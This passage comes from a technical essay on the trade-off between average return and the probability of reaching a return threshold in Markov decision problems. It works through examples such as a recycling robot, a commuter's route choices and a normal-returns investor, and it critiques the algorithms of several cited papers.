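q is not multiplied by γ because discounting applies to the rewards, not to the probability of success. The remaining target is divided by γ to make up for the lower weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.8, a robot that needs a return of 2 and earns nothing in one step needs 2.5 from then on.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) tracks the same quantity with the opposite sign and calls it the agent's stock. A reward r changes the stock from c to (c + r)/γ. The paper credits the idea to Bäuerle and Ott, who introduced it in 2011 to maximise conditional value at risk. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) uses the same update for the same purpose.

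The final test must compare the stock with zero. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that comparing it with any other fixed number is safe only without discounting, because discounting rescales the stock at every step but not the number. The threshold ρ therefore has to be included in the stock's starting value, c = −ρ.

Discounting also makes rounding almost unavoidable, because it makes the total return depend on the order of the rewards. Nearly every order gives a different total, so two possible rewards over 30 steps can produce more than a billion totals. Xia and Pan note that the number of possible targets can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, which rules out solving for all of them. Later rounding errors are discounted too, so rounding the return still needed by at most δ at each step shifts the original threshold by at most δ/(1 − γ) in total.

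### Farhi's learning algorithm

Farhi's version of Q-learning solves the augmented problem by trial and error. It keeps a table Q(s, a, ρ) that estimates the chance of success after taking action a in state s with ρ still to earn. During training, the program usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. After each step, it observes the reward r and the next state s′, and moves its estimate a small way towards

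γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′, ρ − r)

When the return still needed is so low that any future would meet it, the program sets the estimate to 1. An episode ends when the program reaches such a point or runs out of steps. This method does not require the transition probabilities, but its estimates contain sampling error. It also works with a neural network in place of the table. Farhi trained one on road grids of up to 60 × 60 junctions, which took about 16.5 hours with 30 parallel processes.

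Farhi defines success by the discounted return, but the update does not match this definition. It lowers the need to ρ − r without dividing by γ, and it multiplies the probability by γ at every step. If rewards are never negative, the result is the expected value of a score that is γᴺ if the undiscounted return reaches the target after N steps and 0 if it never does. This expected value is neither the probability of success as Farhi defines it nor the probability that the undiscounted return reaches the target.

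In the routing version, N is the number of links in the trip. On Farhi's 5 × 5 grid, a trip between opposite corners has at least eight links, and the training runs used γ = 0.99. An eight-link trip that was certain to arrive in time would score 0.99⁸, or about 0.92. Farhi's equations for routing omit γ, but the algorithm includes it. Farhi describes the learned probabilities for large time budgets as close to 1, which does not show whether γ affected them.

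The factor can also change which route is chosen, because it lowers the score more for routes with more links. Suppose a two-link route arrives in time on 97% of trips and an eight-link route always does. With a factor of 0.99 per link, the two-link route scores 0.99² × 0.97, or about 0.95, and the eight-link route scores 0.99⁸, or about 0.92, so the less reliable route is chosen. If that route also has the lowest average travel time, the price of reliability will appear to be zero, however much longer the eight-link route takes.

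The discount factor γ is unnecessary in routing. *Pruning Techniques for the Stochastic on-time Arrival Problem* (Kobitzsch, Samaranayake and Schieferdecker, 2014) gives the standard equation, which does not discount the probability of arriving on time. In it, a driver with a time budget of τ who takes ω to cross a link has τ − ω left. Setting γ to 1 in Farhi's routing algorithm gives the same equation. The best policy may include loops, so solving the equation by repeated approximation can take any number of rounds. But if every link takes at least some minimum time, the budget limits how many links a driver can use, and a more efficient method is available.

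Farhi's general equation contains another slip, which the algorithm avoids. The equation sums only over outcomes in which the next reward is between 0 and ρ. That is correct for travel times, because a link that takes longer than the budget means failure, but a reward above ρ means the target has been reached. As written, the equation assigns zero probability to reaching 3 when the next reward is 5.

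### Decisions after the outcome is settled

Farhi's general algorithm ends the episode once success is certain. This doesn't affect the probability of success, but it leaves the average return undefined, because in reality the agent would keep acting and earning. The routing algorithm instead stops at failure, when the time budget runs out, so it doesn't specify what a driver who is already late should do. Calculating the average travel time requires a rule for the rest of the journey.

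Once it is settled whether the return will reach the minimum, later decisions cannot affect reliability, so an algorithm that maximises only reliability ranks good and bad ones equally. Suppose that on one trip in ten, the driver runs out of time with ten minutes of road left and could either continue or take a 110-minute detour. Taking the detour would add 100 minutes to each of those trips, or ten minutes to the average across all trips, and a careless calculation would include all ten in the price of reliability.

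The second pass handles these cases automatically. When success is impossible, or certain whatever the agent does, every action ties, so the pass maximises the average return from there on. An analyst without a second pass can get the same result by switching to the mean-optimal policy at that point, but this does not resolve ties that arise earlier. In the two-step example, waiting and recharging tied at the start, when success was still uncertain if the robot searched.

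When an episode has no fixed end, the way an agent breaks ties can also ruin its reliability. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe an agent that can either end the episode with a reward of 1 or stay where it is and earn nothing. It succeeds if its return is above 0, so ending the episode now and ending it one step later are both certain to succeed, and the two actions tie. But an agent that breaks the tie in favour of staying faces the same tie at every later step and never collects the reward. Their general guarantees for endless discounted problems therefore do not cover the threshold objective.

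In this case, choosing the option with the higher average return solves the problem, because ending the episode now gives a return of 1 and ending it a step later gives only γ. A threshold of 0.5 would also solve it, because the return still needed would grow at every step and the agent would have to take the reward before the return needed exceeded 1.

### The recycling robot in full

Corlay and Sibel's original robot collects cans for ever, with γ = 0.8. Let H and L be the average returns from a high and a low battery. A search on a low battery earns 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 on average, so a robot that always searches has

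H = 0.9 + 0.8 × (0.8H + 0.2L)

L = 0.52 + 0.8 × (0.8L + 0.2H)

These equations give H = 3.915 and L = 3.185. If the robot recharges when the battery is low, the second equation becomes L = 0.8H, which gives H = 3.879 and L = 3.103. The table compares three policies for a robot that starts with a low battery.

| Policy | Average return | Chance of at least 2 | Chance of at least 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
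| Always search | 3.18 | At most 95% | At most 93% |
| Wait when low | 2.00 | 100% | 0% |
| Recharge when low, search when high | 3.10 | 100% | Above 99% |

At a threshold of 2, the third policy lowers the apparent price of reliability from 1.18 to at most 0.08. We can compute the exact price by tracking how much more return is needed to reach the threshold.

The highest return that the robot can guarantee is 2 from a low battery and 2.5 from a high one. If it searches on a low battery while it still needs a return of x, a failed search leaves it with a high battery and a need of (x + 1)/0.8. It can guarantee that return only if x is at most 1, because (x + 1)/0.8 would otherwise exceed 2.5. The policy with the highest average return that still guarantees 2 therefore recharges on a low battery while it needs more than 1, and otherwise searches.

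The robot starts with a need of 2, which rises to 2.5 when it recharges. One search brings the need back to 2, a second brings it to 1.375 and a third to 0.59, if the battery does not run low before the third search. After that, the robot can risk searching even on a low battery.

Each time the robot recharges instead of searching, it gives up 3.185 − 0.8 × 3.915 = 0.052 of average return, though later recharges count for less because of discounting. A robot that always recharges when low does so the equivalent of 1.55 times, so it loses 0.08. The robot that tracks its need recharges the equivalent of 1.25 times. Guaranteeing a return of 2 therefore gives up about 0.066 of average return, roughly one eighteenth of the apparent loss.

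Corlay and Sibel ran their algorithm at thresholds of 1.8 and 2.2. At 1.8, it chose to wait when the battery was low. Waiting and recharging are both certain to succeed at this threshold, so they tie. Corlay and Sibel list waiting before recharging, and much standard software returns the first of several equal maxima, so this order could explain the choice. At a threshold of exactly 2, the two actions tie only if a return of exactly 2 counts as success. If the robot had to earn more than 2, waiting would never succeed, while recharging would still succeed with probability 1, because its worst possible run has zero probability.

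At 2.2, the algorithm returned the policy of always searching, although recharging when low is more reliable at this threshold. Always searching is the only policy with the highest average, so the result wrongly implies a price of zero. Under the recharging policy, the robot needs a further return of 2.75 after its first recharge and 2.31 after one search. If the battery is still high, which has a probability of 80%, success is certain, because a high battery guarantees 2.5. If the battery has run low, the robot recharges and searches again, after which it needs 2.49 and has another 80% chance of being safe. These two chances add up to 96%, and later ones bring the total above 99%.

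A robot that always searches has a 20% chance of failing its first search. It then needs a return of 4, starting from a high battery, when the most it can get is 4.5. There is a 34% chance that another search fails in the next six steps, which makes this impossible. At least 0.2 × 0.34, or about 7%, of its runs therefore miss the threshold. The true price of reliability at 2.2 must be above zero, so the algorithm's choices give a price that is too high at one threshold and too low at the other.

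The algorithm has the general weakness of using the same threshold in every state. It chooses the action most likely to bring the return from that state onwards above the original threshold, ignoring the rewards already earned and the discounting so far. After recharging, for example, the robot needs 2.75, but the algorithm still uses 2.2. In Xu and Mannor's two-step gamble, the same approach would take the sure 0 even after a loss and succeed half the time instead of three times out of four.

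This weakness does not fully explain the result at 2.2, because recharging whenever the battery is low requires no memory of past earnings. The algorithm also directly compares recharging with searching. Even if the robot always searched after its first recharge, its chance of reaching 2.2 would be more than 95%, so an exact calculation should have favoured recharging. Corlay and Sibel group similar returns into bins to keep the calculation manageable, and the resulting error may have reversed the comparison. They give no bound on this error.

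## Tracing the trade-off curve between the extremes

Someone who would accept less than the highest attainable reliability needs the trade-off curve, which gives, for a fixed threshold, the highest average return attainable at each level of reliability. At reliability level α, the gap between V* and this curve is cost(ρ, α).

### A commuter with 40 minutes

*Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) describes an employee who can get to work by car, train or bicycle. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. Driving takes 33 minutes on average, but heavy traffic makes it 71 minutes one day in ten. The train takes 37 minutes if it is on time, as it is nine days in ten. If it is late, the employee can wait three minutes for another nine-in-ten chance that it comes, as many times as necessary, or go home and take the car or the bicycle.

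The calculations below also assume that the car takes 21 minutes in light traffic (20% of days) and 31 in medium traffic (70%), which fits the average of 33. They assume that the walk home from the station takes two minutes, the same as the walk there. The employee has to arrive within 40 minutes, so the threshold is a return of −40.

| Policy | Chance of arriving within 40 minutes | Average time (minutes) |
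|---|---|---|
| Drive | 90% | 33.00 |
| Take the train, but go home and drive if it is late | 99% | 37.00 |
| Take the train, wait once if it is late, then go home and drive | 99.9% | 37.30 |
| Take the train and wait as long as necessary | 99% | 37.33 |

Under the third policy, the journey takes 37 minutes 90% of the time and 40 minutes 9% of the time. In the remaining 1% of cases, the employee spends seven minutes going to the station, waiting and walking home, and then drives. The whole journey then takes 28 minutes in light traffic and 38 in medium traffic. The employee is late only if traffic is also heavy, which happens on one journey in a thousand.

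The recursion on the augmented state confirms that no policy has more than a 99.9% chance of arriving in time. The price of reliability is therefore 37.3 − 33 = 4.3 minutes for an increase of 9.9 percentage points in that chance, or about 0.43 minutes per point.

The result depends on the walk home being short. After one wait, five minutes have passed, and a drive in medium traffic takes 31, which leaves four minutes for the walk. If the walk took longer, the third policy would succeed only 99.2% of the time.

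Randour and colleagues look for a policy that succeeds at least 95% of the time and choose the last one in the table, which succeeds 99% of the time. They do not ask whether a faster policy would also meet the requirement. Going home to drive after the first delay is equally reliable and 20 seconds faster on average, and much better options exist if 95% is enough.

### The chance-constrained program

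Finding the best average return at a required reliability α is a chance-constrained problem. Xu and Mannor solve it with the same augmented state that they use to maximise reliability, but they end each episode with two rewards, the total return and a reward of 1 for meeting the threshold. They then maximise the average of the first while keeping the average of the second, which is the policy's reliability, at α or above.

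A linear program can do this. Its variables are probabilities: zₖ(s, x, a) is the probability that, with k steps left, the agent is in state s, still needs a return of x and takes action a. At the start, these probabilities must add up to 1 across the actions available in (s₀, ρ). From then on, the probability of acting in an augmented state must equal the probability of arriving there:

Σ zₖ(s′, x′, a′) over all a′ = Σ zₖ₊₁(s, x, a) · p(s′, r | s, a) over all s, x, a and r with x − r = x′

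Let z₀(s, x) be the probability of ending in state s with x still needed. An agent that ends there has earned ρ − x, so the program is to

maximise Σ (ρ − x) · z₀(s, x)

subject to Σ z₀(s, x) over all x ≤ 0 being at least α

and to the equations above, with no negative probabilities. The solution also gives the policy. In each augmented state, the agent takes action a with a probability equal to that action's share of the total for the state.

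The program's size grows with the augmented state space. Even checking whether any policy satisfies the constraint is the NP-hard problem from the previous section, so Xu and Mannor's method is again pseudo-polynomial. For travel times, Randour and colleagues cite a stronger result, that this check is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes.

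### Why the best policy may toss a coin

Randomisation can raise the average return at a required level of reliability, though it cannot raise the highest attainable reliability. In the commuting example, suppose the employee needs a 95% chance of arriving in time. Driving is not reliable enough, and the fastest deterministic policy that qualifies takes 37 minutes on average and succeeds 99% of the time. If the employee instead chooses at random, driving with probability 49.5% and otherwise following the 99.9% policy, the overall chance of success is 95% and the average time is 35.2 minutes. Meeting the 95% requirement then adds 2.2 minutes to the average commute instead of 4.

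The difference is largest just above the reliability of the mean-optimal policy. At 91% reliability, a deterministic policy still loses 4 minutes on average, while a random choice loses 0.43 minutes.

The agent needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions. The linear program has one equation for each augmented state and one extra constraint for reliability, so it always has a best solution in which the number of positive variables is at most one more than the number of augmented states the agent might visit. Each of these states needs at least one action, so at most one of them can have two. For the employee, that state is home at the start of the journey.

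Whether a coin toss is acceptable depends on what the 95% is for. It is an average over all mornings, and once the coin has selected the car, the employee's chance that day is 90%. An employer who counts late arrivals over a year would have no reason to object, and the employee could even use a rota instead of a coin. But someone with a single important meeting may want a 95% chance after the toss as well as before it. For them, the relevant figure is the average return given up without randomizing, so published figures should state whether they allow randomization.

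The program can also compute the price of reliability itself if α is set to q*(ρ), but the result is sensitive to small errors in α. If α is slightly too high, the program has no solution, and if it is slightly too low, the solution mixes in a less reliable policy that shortens the average trip, so the price comes out too small. In the earlier example of three roads to the airport, the last 0.1 percentage points of reliability add four minutes, so setting α 0.01 points too low makes the price 0.4 minutes too small.

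### Weighted sums and the marginal price

A simpler method is to combine the two rewards into one. For some weight λ ≥ 0, the agent maximises

E[G] + λ · P(G ≥ ρ)

This is an ordinary average-return problem on the augmented state, with a bonus of λ for reaching the threshold. Any standard algorithm can solve it, and it always has a deterministic solution. Raising λ from zero produces increasingly reliable policies.

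For the employee, λ is measured in minutes per percentage point. Driving has a score of −33 + 90λ, and the 99.9% policy has −37.3 + 99.9λ. Driving scores higher if λ is below 4.3/9.9, or about 0.434, and the 99.9% policy scores higher if λ is above that. Multiplying by 100 converts this switching point to 43.4 minutes for each late arrival avoided. If being late is about as bad as an extra half-hour of travel, the employee should drive.

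The middle policy, going home to drive after the first delay, is never the best choice because no λ lets it beat both of the others. It beats driving only if 9 extra points are worth at least 4 minutes, so λ must be at least 0.444. It beats the 99.9% policy only if 0.9 points are worth no more than 0.3 minutes, so λ must be at most 0.333.

The middle policy is inconsistent when viewed from the station. By taking the train, the employee gives up at least 0.434 minutes for each percentage point of reliability. If the train is late, waiting once instead of going home raises the chance of success from 90% to 99% and adds three minutes to the average, or 0.333 minutes per point. Someone who thought the first trade-off worthwhile should also accept the second, which takes fewer minutes per point.

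On a graph of average time against reliability, the middle policy lies slightly on the slower side of the straight line between the other two. At 99% reliability, the line is at 36.91 minutes and the policy is at 37. An employee who follows the 99.9% policy on ten mornings out of eleven and drives on the other is just as reliable and about five seconds faster on average. Few people would mix policies to save five seconds, so the middle policy is a sensible choice at 99%, but an analyst who relied only on weighted sums would not find it.

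By contrast, the middle road to the airport lies well on the better side of the line between the motorway and the back road, and any λ between 0.05 and 40 minutes per point selects it.

If the agent may randomise, the trade-off curve consists of straight segments between policies that can be found by maximising weighted sums. The slope of a segment is the marginal price of reliability, meaning the average return given up for one more point of reliability. It equals both the value of λ at which the policies at the two ends of the segment tie and the multiplier on the linear program's reliability constraint. The multiplier is zero when α is below the reliability that a mean-optimal policy provides. At a corner of the curve, where the slope changes, a range of multipliers is valid.

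As α rises, each additional point of reliability reduces the average return by at least as much as the point before it. Otherwise the curve would have a dent, and mixing the policies on either side of the dent would give a higher average than the curve shows. This can't happen, because the curve already shows the highest average possible at each α. In the commuting example, every point above 90% reduces the average by the same amount.

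Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, found that the trade-off became steep at high reliability. They trained a simulated hopping robot, with 10% random noise in its actions, to reach a goal safely at low cost. Success here means reaching the goal without entering an unsafe area, not earning a minimum return. When the required probability of success was between 0.1 and 0.7, the robot usually reached the goal at a moderate cost. Raising the requirement to between 0.8 and 1 increased the cost sharply but improved the success rate only marginally.

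The robot's success rate can be much higher than these settings. With a setting of 0.5, it reached the goal about 94% of the time, because the training method tends to overshoot the requirement. To find how much each increase in reliability adds to the cost, one would have to plot cost against the success rate the robot actually achieved.

### Finding the whole curve with weighted sums

Weighted sums can trace the curve without trying many arbitrary values of λ. The analyst first computes the two ends, which are the most reliable mean-optimal policy and the policy with the highest average return among the most reliable ones. The slope of the line between them gives the next λ to try. If this λ yields a policy with a better weighted sum than the two ends, that policy lies beyond the line, and the analyst repeats the procedure between it and each end. Otherwise, the line is part of the curve.

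The commuting example takes three runs, two to find the ends and one to confirm that no policy lies beyond the line between them. The example with three roads to the airport takes five. A curve with k corners, counting both ends, takes at most 2k − 1 runs, though ties between policies can complicate this.

Stopping the search early still gives useful limits on the best average return. If M is the best score for some λ, no policy with a reliability of at least α can average more than M − λα. With λ = 0.4, for example, driving is the employee's best policy and scores −33 + 0.4 × 90 = 3. Any policy that succeeds at least 95% of the time must average at least 0.4 × 95 − 3 = 35 minutes. The true minimum is 35.2, so a single run with a roughly suitable weight gives a close limit. The best average return is also at least as high as that of any policy found so far, or any mixture of those policies,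 that meets the reliability requirement.

In *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation*, Schmalz and Trevizan (2025) use weighted sums to solve for one required level at a time. Their algorithm, CARL, minimises one expected cost while keeping others within limits. The chance constraint fits this form if the problem uses the augmented state and each failure has a cost of 1. For each set of weights, CARL solves an ordinary planning problem, which gives a bound on the best possible cost. It then adjusts the weights to make this bound as tight as possible. Several deterministic policies may tie at the final weights, and CARL solves a set of linear equations and inequalities to find the mixture of them that meets the limits.

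In tests that allowed 30 minutes of computing time per problem, CARL solved 1,264 of 1,290 planning problems, which included rescue flights by drone and the control of lifts. The best earlier methods, which use linear programs similar to the one above, solved 808. For each planning problem it completed, CARL had to solve an average of only 6.7 weighted problems.

All 26 failures were on lift problems, which have at least four constraints each. CARL normally adjusts one weight at a time. With several constraints this can get stuck, and CARL then has to switch to a much slower method. A trade-off curve has only one constraint, so there is only one weight to adjust, and the search always succeeds. The earlier methods were still faster on some problems with tight limits, which suggests CARL's advantage may be smaller near the most reliable end of a curve.

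The ties at the final weight also explain why requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem harder. Schmalz and Trevizan describe an earlier algorithm by Hong and Williams that searches for the weights in much the same way. Because the best deterministic policy may not be optimal for any weights, the algorithm must then check deterministic policies one by one until it has established which is best. In the commuting example, this second stage would find the middle policy.

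### A curve for every state and budget

Another approach computes the trade-off for every state and remaining budget, starting with the smallest budgets. Meggendorfer (2022) developed it in *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* to minimise conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. For each state and budget, the algorithm stores a Pareto set of every attainable combination of two quantities, along with every worse combination. The quantities are the probability of reaching the goal within the budget and the expected cost after the budget runs out, which is zero for journeys that have already ended.

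Meggendorfer proves that each set is a convex polygon whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. The algorithm therefore only has to store the corners.

These sets leave out what the agent uses before the budget runs out, so they do not show the price of reliability. With a limit of 40 minutes, an employee who drives is 31 minutes late on one day in ten, which is an expected lateness of 3.1 minutes. The 99.9% policy has an expected lateness of 0.04 minutes and is better than driving on both of Meggendorfer's measures, so the employee appears to gain reliability without giving anything up.

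Counting the whole journey instead corrects this. Let S(s, b) be the set of attainable pairs of on-time probability and average remaining time, for an agent in state s with a budget of b. If action a takes time cₐ, then

S(s, b) = conv ⋃ₐ [ (0, cₐ) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · S(s′, b − cₐ) ]

The sum takes one pair from each possible next state's set and averages these pairs using the transition probabilities. The union collects the results for all actions, and "conv" adds every mixture of them. At the destination, the pair is (1, 0) if the budget has not run out. At any other state, once the budget has run out, the pair consists of 0 and the shortest average remaining time.

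For the employee, the calculation goes as follows, leaving out pairs that are worse on both counts.

| Situation | Minutes left | Best pairs of on-time chance and average remaining time |
|---|---|---|
| At the station after two delays | 35 | 90% and 35 |
| At the station after one delay | 38 | 90% and 35; 99% and 38 |
| At home | 40 | 90% and 33; 99.9% and 37.3 |

After one delay, going home to drive gives the first pair and waiting once gives the second, and both are corners of the curve at that point. When calculated from home, these pairs correspond to the 99% and 99.9% policies, and driving immediately adds a third pair at 90%. The 99% policy is then dropped because it falls on the wrong side of the line between the other two. The algorithm can safely discard it if the employee may randomise, but a search for the best deterministic policy would have to keep it.

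Meggendorfer compared the original version of this algorithm, which uses Pareto sets, with a series of linear programs. The tests ran on an ordinary desktop computer and considered the worst 10% of outcomes. In one problem, a robot had to cross a room while avoiding a janitor. With 6,396 states, the linear programs took almost 40 minutes and the algorithm took 11 seconds. With 12,796 states, the linear programs had not finished after an hour, while the algorithm took 221 seconds. On a model of a computer network protocol with 138,130 states, the linear programs ran out of memory, while the algorithm took three seconds, no longer than minimising the expected cost alone.

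The running times depend on the number of states, the budget and how many corners the sets have. The relevant budgets in these tests were all below 170 steps. Meggendorfer found that merging very close corners made the algorithm faster, and conjectured that the resulting error could be bounded. Computing the price requires including the time spent within the budget, which could produce more corners, so these running times are only a rough guide to how long a full trade-off curve would take.

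### A shortcut that ignores the running total

All of these methods need the augmented state, which can be too large to handle. Marthe and colleagues avoid it by searching a small family of policies that are easier to compute. They use the entropic risk measure, a version of Howard and Matheson's exponential criterion. It scores a policy by

(1/β) · log E[exp(βG)]

with β below zero for a cautious agent. Close to zero, the score is almost the same as the average return. The further β is below zero, the more the lowest returns count.

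The exponential makes the running total irrelevant. If the agent has earned g so far and earns G′ from now on, exp(β(g + G′)) equals exp(βg) · exp(βG′). The first factor is the same whatever the agent does next, so it cannot change which action is best. The policy needs only the ordinary state and the number of steps left as inputs.

Chernoff's bound connects this measure to the chance of falling short. For any threshold T and any β below zero,

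P(G ≤ T) ≤ E[exp(β(G − T))]

The bracketed quantity on the right is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever the return is T or less, so its average is at least the probability on the left. A policy that makes the right-hand side small therefore has a small chance of failure. Here a return of exactly T counts as a failure, unlike in the definition of reliability used so far.

The bound can be loose, so Marthe and colleagues use it mainly as a reason to consider this family of policies. The best policy changes at only a limited number of values of β. Their algorithm looks for these values and collects the best policies between them, along with the full distribution of returns for each. The analyst can then calculate the actual probability of failure under each policy and choose the policy with the lowest, for any threshold, without running the algorithm again.

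The test case is a shop that can hold ten units of a product and decides how many to order in each of ten periods. Demand is random, and the shop pays for orders and storage. The algorithm found 20 policies. The table gives the published probabilities as failures per million episodes and each threshold as a share of the highest average return.

| Threshold | Mean-optimal policy | Best of the 20 policies | Best possible with the running total |
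|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 111 | 12.6 | 0.63 |
| 33% | 424 | 84 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 5,730 | 3,260 | 785 |
| 66% | 46,200 | 39,100 | 16,500 |
| 75% | 97,700 | 87,800 | 44,700 |

At the lowest threshold, the best of the 20 policies fails about one ninth as often as the mean-optimal policy. The policy with the smallest Chernoff bound has 23.3 failures per million, almost twice as many as the best policy. But a policy that used the running total would fail one twentieth as often as the best of the 20.

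How serious this loss is depends on the measure. In percentage points, the family achieves 89% of the possible improvement at the lowest threshold, because failures are so rare that there is little left to gain. It achieves half at the 50% threshold and only 19% at the 75% threshold. At 75%, a shop that tracked its earnings could cut its risk of falling short from 9.8% to 4.5%, while the best of the 20 policies cuts it only to 8.8%.

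The running total matters in this problem because the shop earns an uncertain amount in every period. Two shops with the same stock and the same time left can be at very different distances from the threshold, so the best order for one may be wrong for the other. In a second test, an agent had to cross a grid beside a cliff and received a reward only when it fell or reached the goal. Its running total was zero until then, so tracking it added no information. The best policy in the family matched the true optimum, with a 3.72% chance of falling, compared with 4.50% for the mean-optimal policy.

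Marthe and colleagues do not report the average returns of their policies, so their results do not show how much average return is given up for reliability. Their method could be used to measure this, since it computes each policy's full distribution of returns. Plotting the average return of all 20 policies against their reliability would give an approximate trade-off curve that starts at the mean-optimal policy. This curve could never lie above the true one, so it would either match or overstate the average return given up for a given level of reliability.

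The family may not contain a policy that reaches q*(ρ), so the price at the most reliable end could be too high or too low. In Xu and Mannor's two-step gamble, an extreme case, the best policy for every β below zero is always to take the sure 0. The family therefore consists of a single policy, and the price appears to be zero instead of 0.25.

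## How the price changes with the threshold

A trade-off curve holds the threshold fixed, but the price of reliability also changes with the threshold. A more lenient minimum can even have a higher price. The commuting network is small enough to work out the price for every time limit.

### The commuter's time limit

*Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (Randour, 2016) confirms the driving times and traffic probabilities assumed above. The table is calculated from this set-up and still assumes a two-minute walk home from the station. The price is the average time minus the 33 minutes for driving.

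| Time limit (minutes) | Best chance of arriving in time | Fastest policy with that chance | Average time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | 0% | Drive | 33.00 | 0 |
| 21–30 | 20% | Drive | 33.00 | 0 |
| 31–36 | 90% | Drive | 33.00 | 0 |
| 37–39 | 99% | Train, but go home and drive if it is late | 37.00 | 4.00 |
| 40–42 | 99.9% | Train, wait once, then go home and drive | 37.30 | 4.30 |
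| 43–44 | 99.99% | Train, wait twice, then go home and drive | 37.33 | 4.33 |
| 45–48 | 100% | Cycle | 45.00 | 12.00 |
| 49–51 | 100% | Train, but go home and cycle if it is late | 38.20 | 5.20 |
| 52–54 | 100% | Train, wait once, then go home and cycle | 37.42 | 4.42 |
| 55–70 | 100% | Train, wait two to seven times, then go home and cycle | 37.34 to 37.33 | 4.34 to 4.33 |
| 71 or more | 100% | Drive | 33.00 | 0 |

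The price is zero at both ends of the table. With a limit of 30 minutes, the employee will probably be late whatever they choose, but driving at least gives a 20% chance of being on time. With a limit of 71 minutes, driving always gets them there on time.

In between, the price nearly triples when the limit rises from 44 to 45 minutes. At 45 minutes, the employee could still follow the policy from the row above, which is late on one morning in 10,000 and averages 37.33 minutes. But cycling is now certain to be fast enough, and the price of reliability is based on the most reliable policy, however small its advantage. Raising the chance of arriving on time by the last hundredth of a percentage point adds 7.67 minutes to the average journey, or about 53 days of extra travel for each late arrival avoided.

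At 49 minutes, the price drops again because the employee has time to try the train first. Walking to the station and back takes four minutes, which leaves exactly 45 for the bicycle. The employee then cycles on only one morning in ten, and the average falls from 45 minutes to 38.2. Every additional three minutes allows one more wait for the train, but each extra wait lowers the average by less because the employee seldom needs it.

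The spike disappears if we require a 99% chance of arriving within the limit instead of the best possible chance. Taking the train, and going home to drive if the train is late, gives a 99% chance for any limit from 37 to 70 minutes. No other deterministic policy that meets this requirement is faster on average, so the average time given up is 4 minutes across the whole range.

### Finding the spike in advance

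An analyst can find the first limit that allows certainty without tracking the time used so far. Randour and colleagues do this by treating chance as an opponent who always picks the worst possible outcome. Let C(s, i) be the shortest time within which the agent can be sure of arriving from state s in at most i steps. It is zero at the destination and infinite elsewhere when i is zero. After that,

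C(s, i) = min{ C(s, i − 1), min over a of max over s′ of [ w(a) + C(s′, i − 1) ] }

where w(a) is the time that action a takes and s′ ranges over the states it can lead to. From home, driving guarantees 71 minutes and cycling 45. Trying the train guarantees nothing better, because the opponent can always delay it. The answer is 45, the start of the spike. When every action takes some time, the calculation needs no more steps than there are states, so it is fast even in large networks.

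The price is harder to compute when the time limit can be met with certainty. Randour and colleagues first remove every action that could make the employee late, given the time already used, and then minimise the average time using the actions that remain. This problem is NP-hard. For a limit of 60 minutes, their solution is to try the train and switch to cycling after three consecutive delays. They report that the journey then takes at most 58 minutes, and about 37.34 minutes on average.

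These figures also provide a check on the assumption about the walk home. If the employee waits three times and then walks home in two minutes, the longest journey is 58 minutes and the average is 37.33. Two waits and a five-minute walk fit the figures about equally well, with the same longest journey and an average just under 37.35. With the longer walk, the spike would last until 51 minutes instead of 48, after which the price would fall to 5.5 instead of 5.2, but the pattern would be the same.

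### A smooth example

The commuter has only a few ways to travel, so the price changes in steps. For a smooth case, suppose that an investor can choose any standard deviation σ from 1 to 8, and that the return is normally distributed with a mean of

m(σ) = 4 + 4σ − σ²/2

Taking more risk raises the mean until σ reaches 4, where the mean is 12, and lowers it after that. V* is therefore 12.

The chance of a return of at least ρ is Φ((m − ρ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The ratio (m − ρ)/σ is the number of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds the threshold. Because Φ is an increasing function, the most reliable option has the highest value of this ratio. Choosing that option is the safety-first rule, which the economist A. D. Roy proposed in 1952 for investors who want to avoid a disastrous loss.

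In this example, the ratio is

(m − ρ)/σ = 4 − σ/2 − (ρ − 4)/σ

Its derivative with respect to σ is −1/2 + (ρ − 4)/σ², which is zero at

σ = √(2(ρ − 4))

This lies between 1 and 8 for thresholds from 4.5 to 36. The investor should choose σ = 1 for lower thresholds and σ = 8 for higher ones. The price is

12 − m(σ) = (σ − 4)²/2

| Threshold | σ of the most reliable option | Its mean | Price | Its chance of success | Chance with the best mean |
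|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.5 | 4.5 | Above 99.99% | 99.87% |
| 6 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 97.7% | 93.3% |
| 8 | 2.83 | 11.31 | 0.69 | 87.9% | 84.1% |
| 12 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 4.90 | 11.60 | 0.40 | 18.4% | 15.9% |
| 22 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The price is 2 at thresholds of both 6 and 22, but an investor who needs 6 gives up average return to reduce the variance, while one who needs 22 gives it up to increase the variance. The direction changes at 12, the highest mean available. Below 12, the mean can exceed the threshold, and lower variance then keeps more of the distribution above it. Above 12, every option falls short on average, so higher variance helps by making an unusually good result more likely.

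Roy's principle was not meant for that second case. *Roy’s Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) describes it as minimising the probability of disaster while keeping expected final wealth at or above the disaster level. Here, that condition rules out every threshold above 12. The condition is reasonable when the threshold marks a disaster that the investor expects to avoid, but it means the principle can't be used by a firm that needs 22 to repay its debts.

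Close to the best mean, small changes in risk have almost no effect on the average. With a threshold of 8, lowering σ from 4 to 3.5 reduces the mean by only 0.125 but raises the chance of success from 84.1% to 86.6%. That is about two thirds of the possible improvement, for less than a fifth of the reduction in the mean needed to get all of it. In the commuting network, by contrast, each percentage point of reliability above 90% took about the same amount of extra time.

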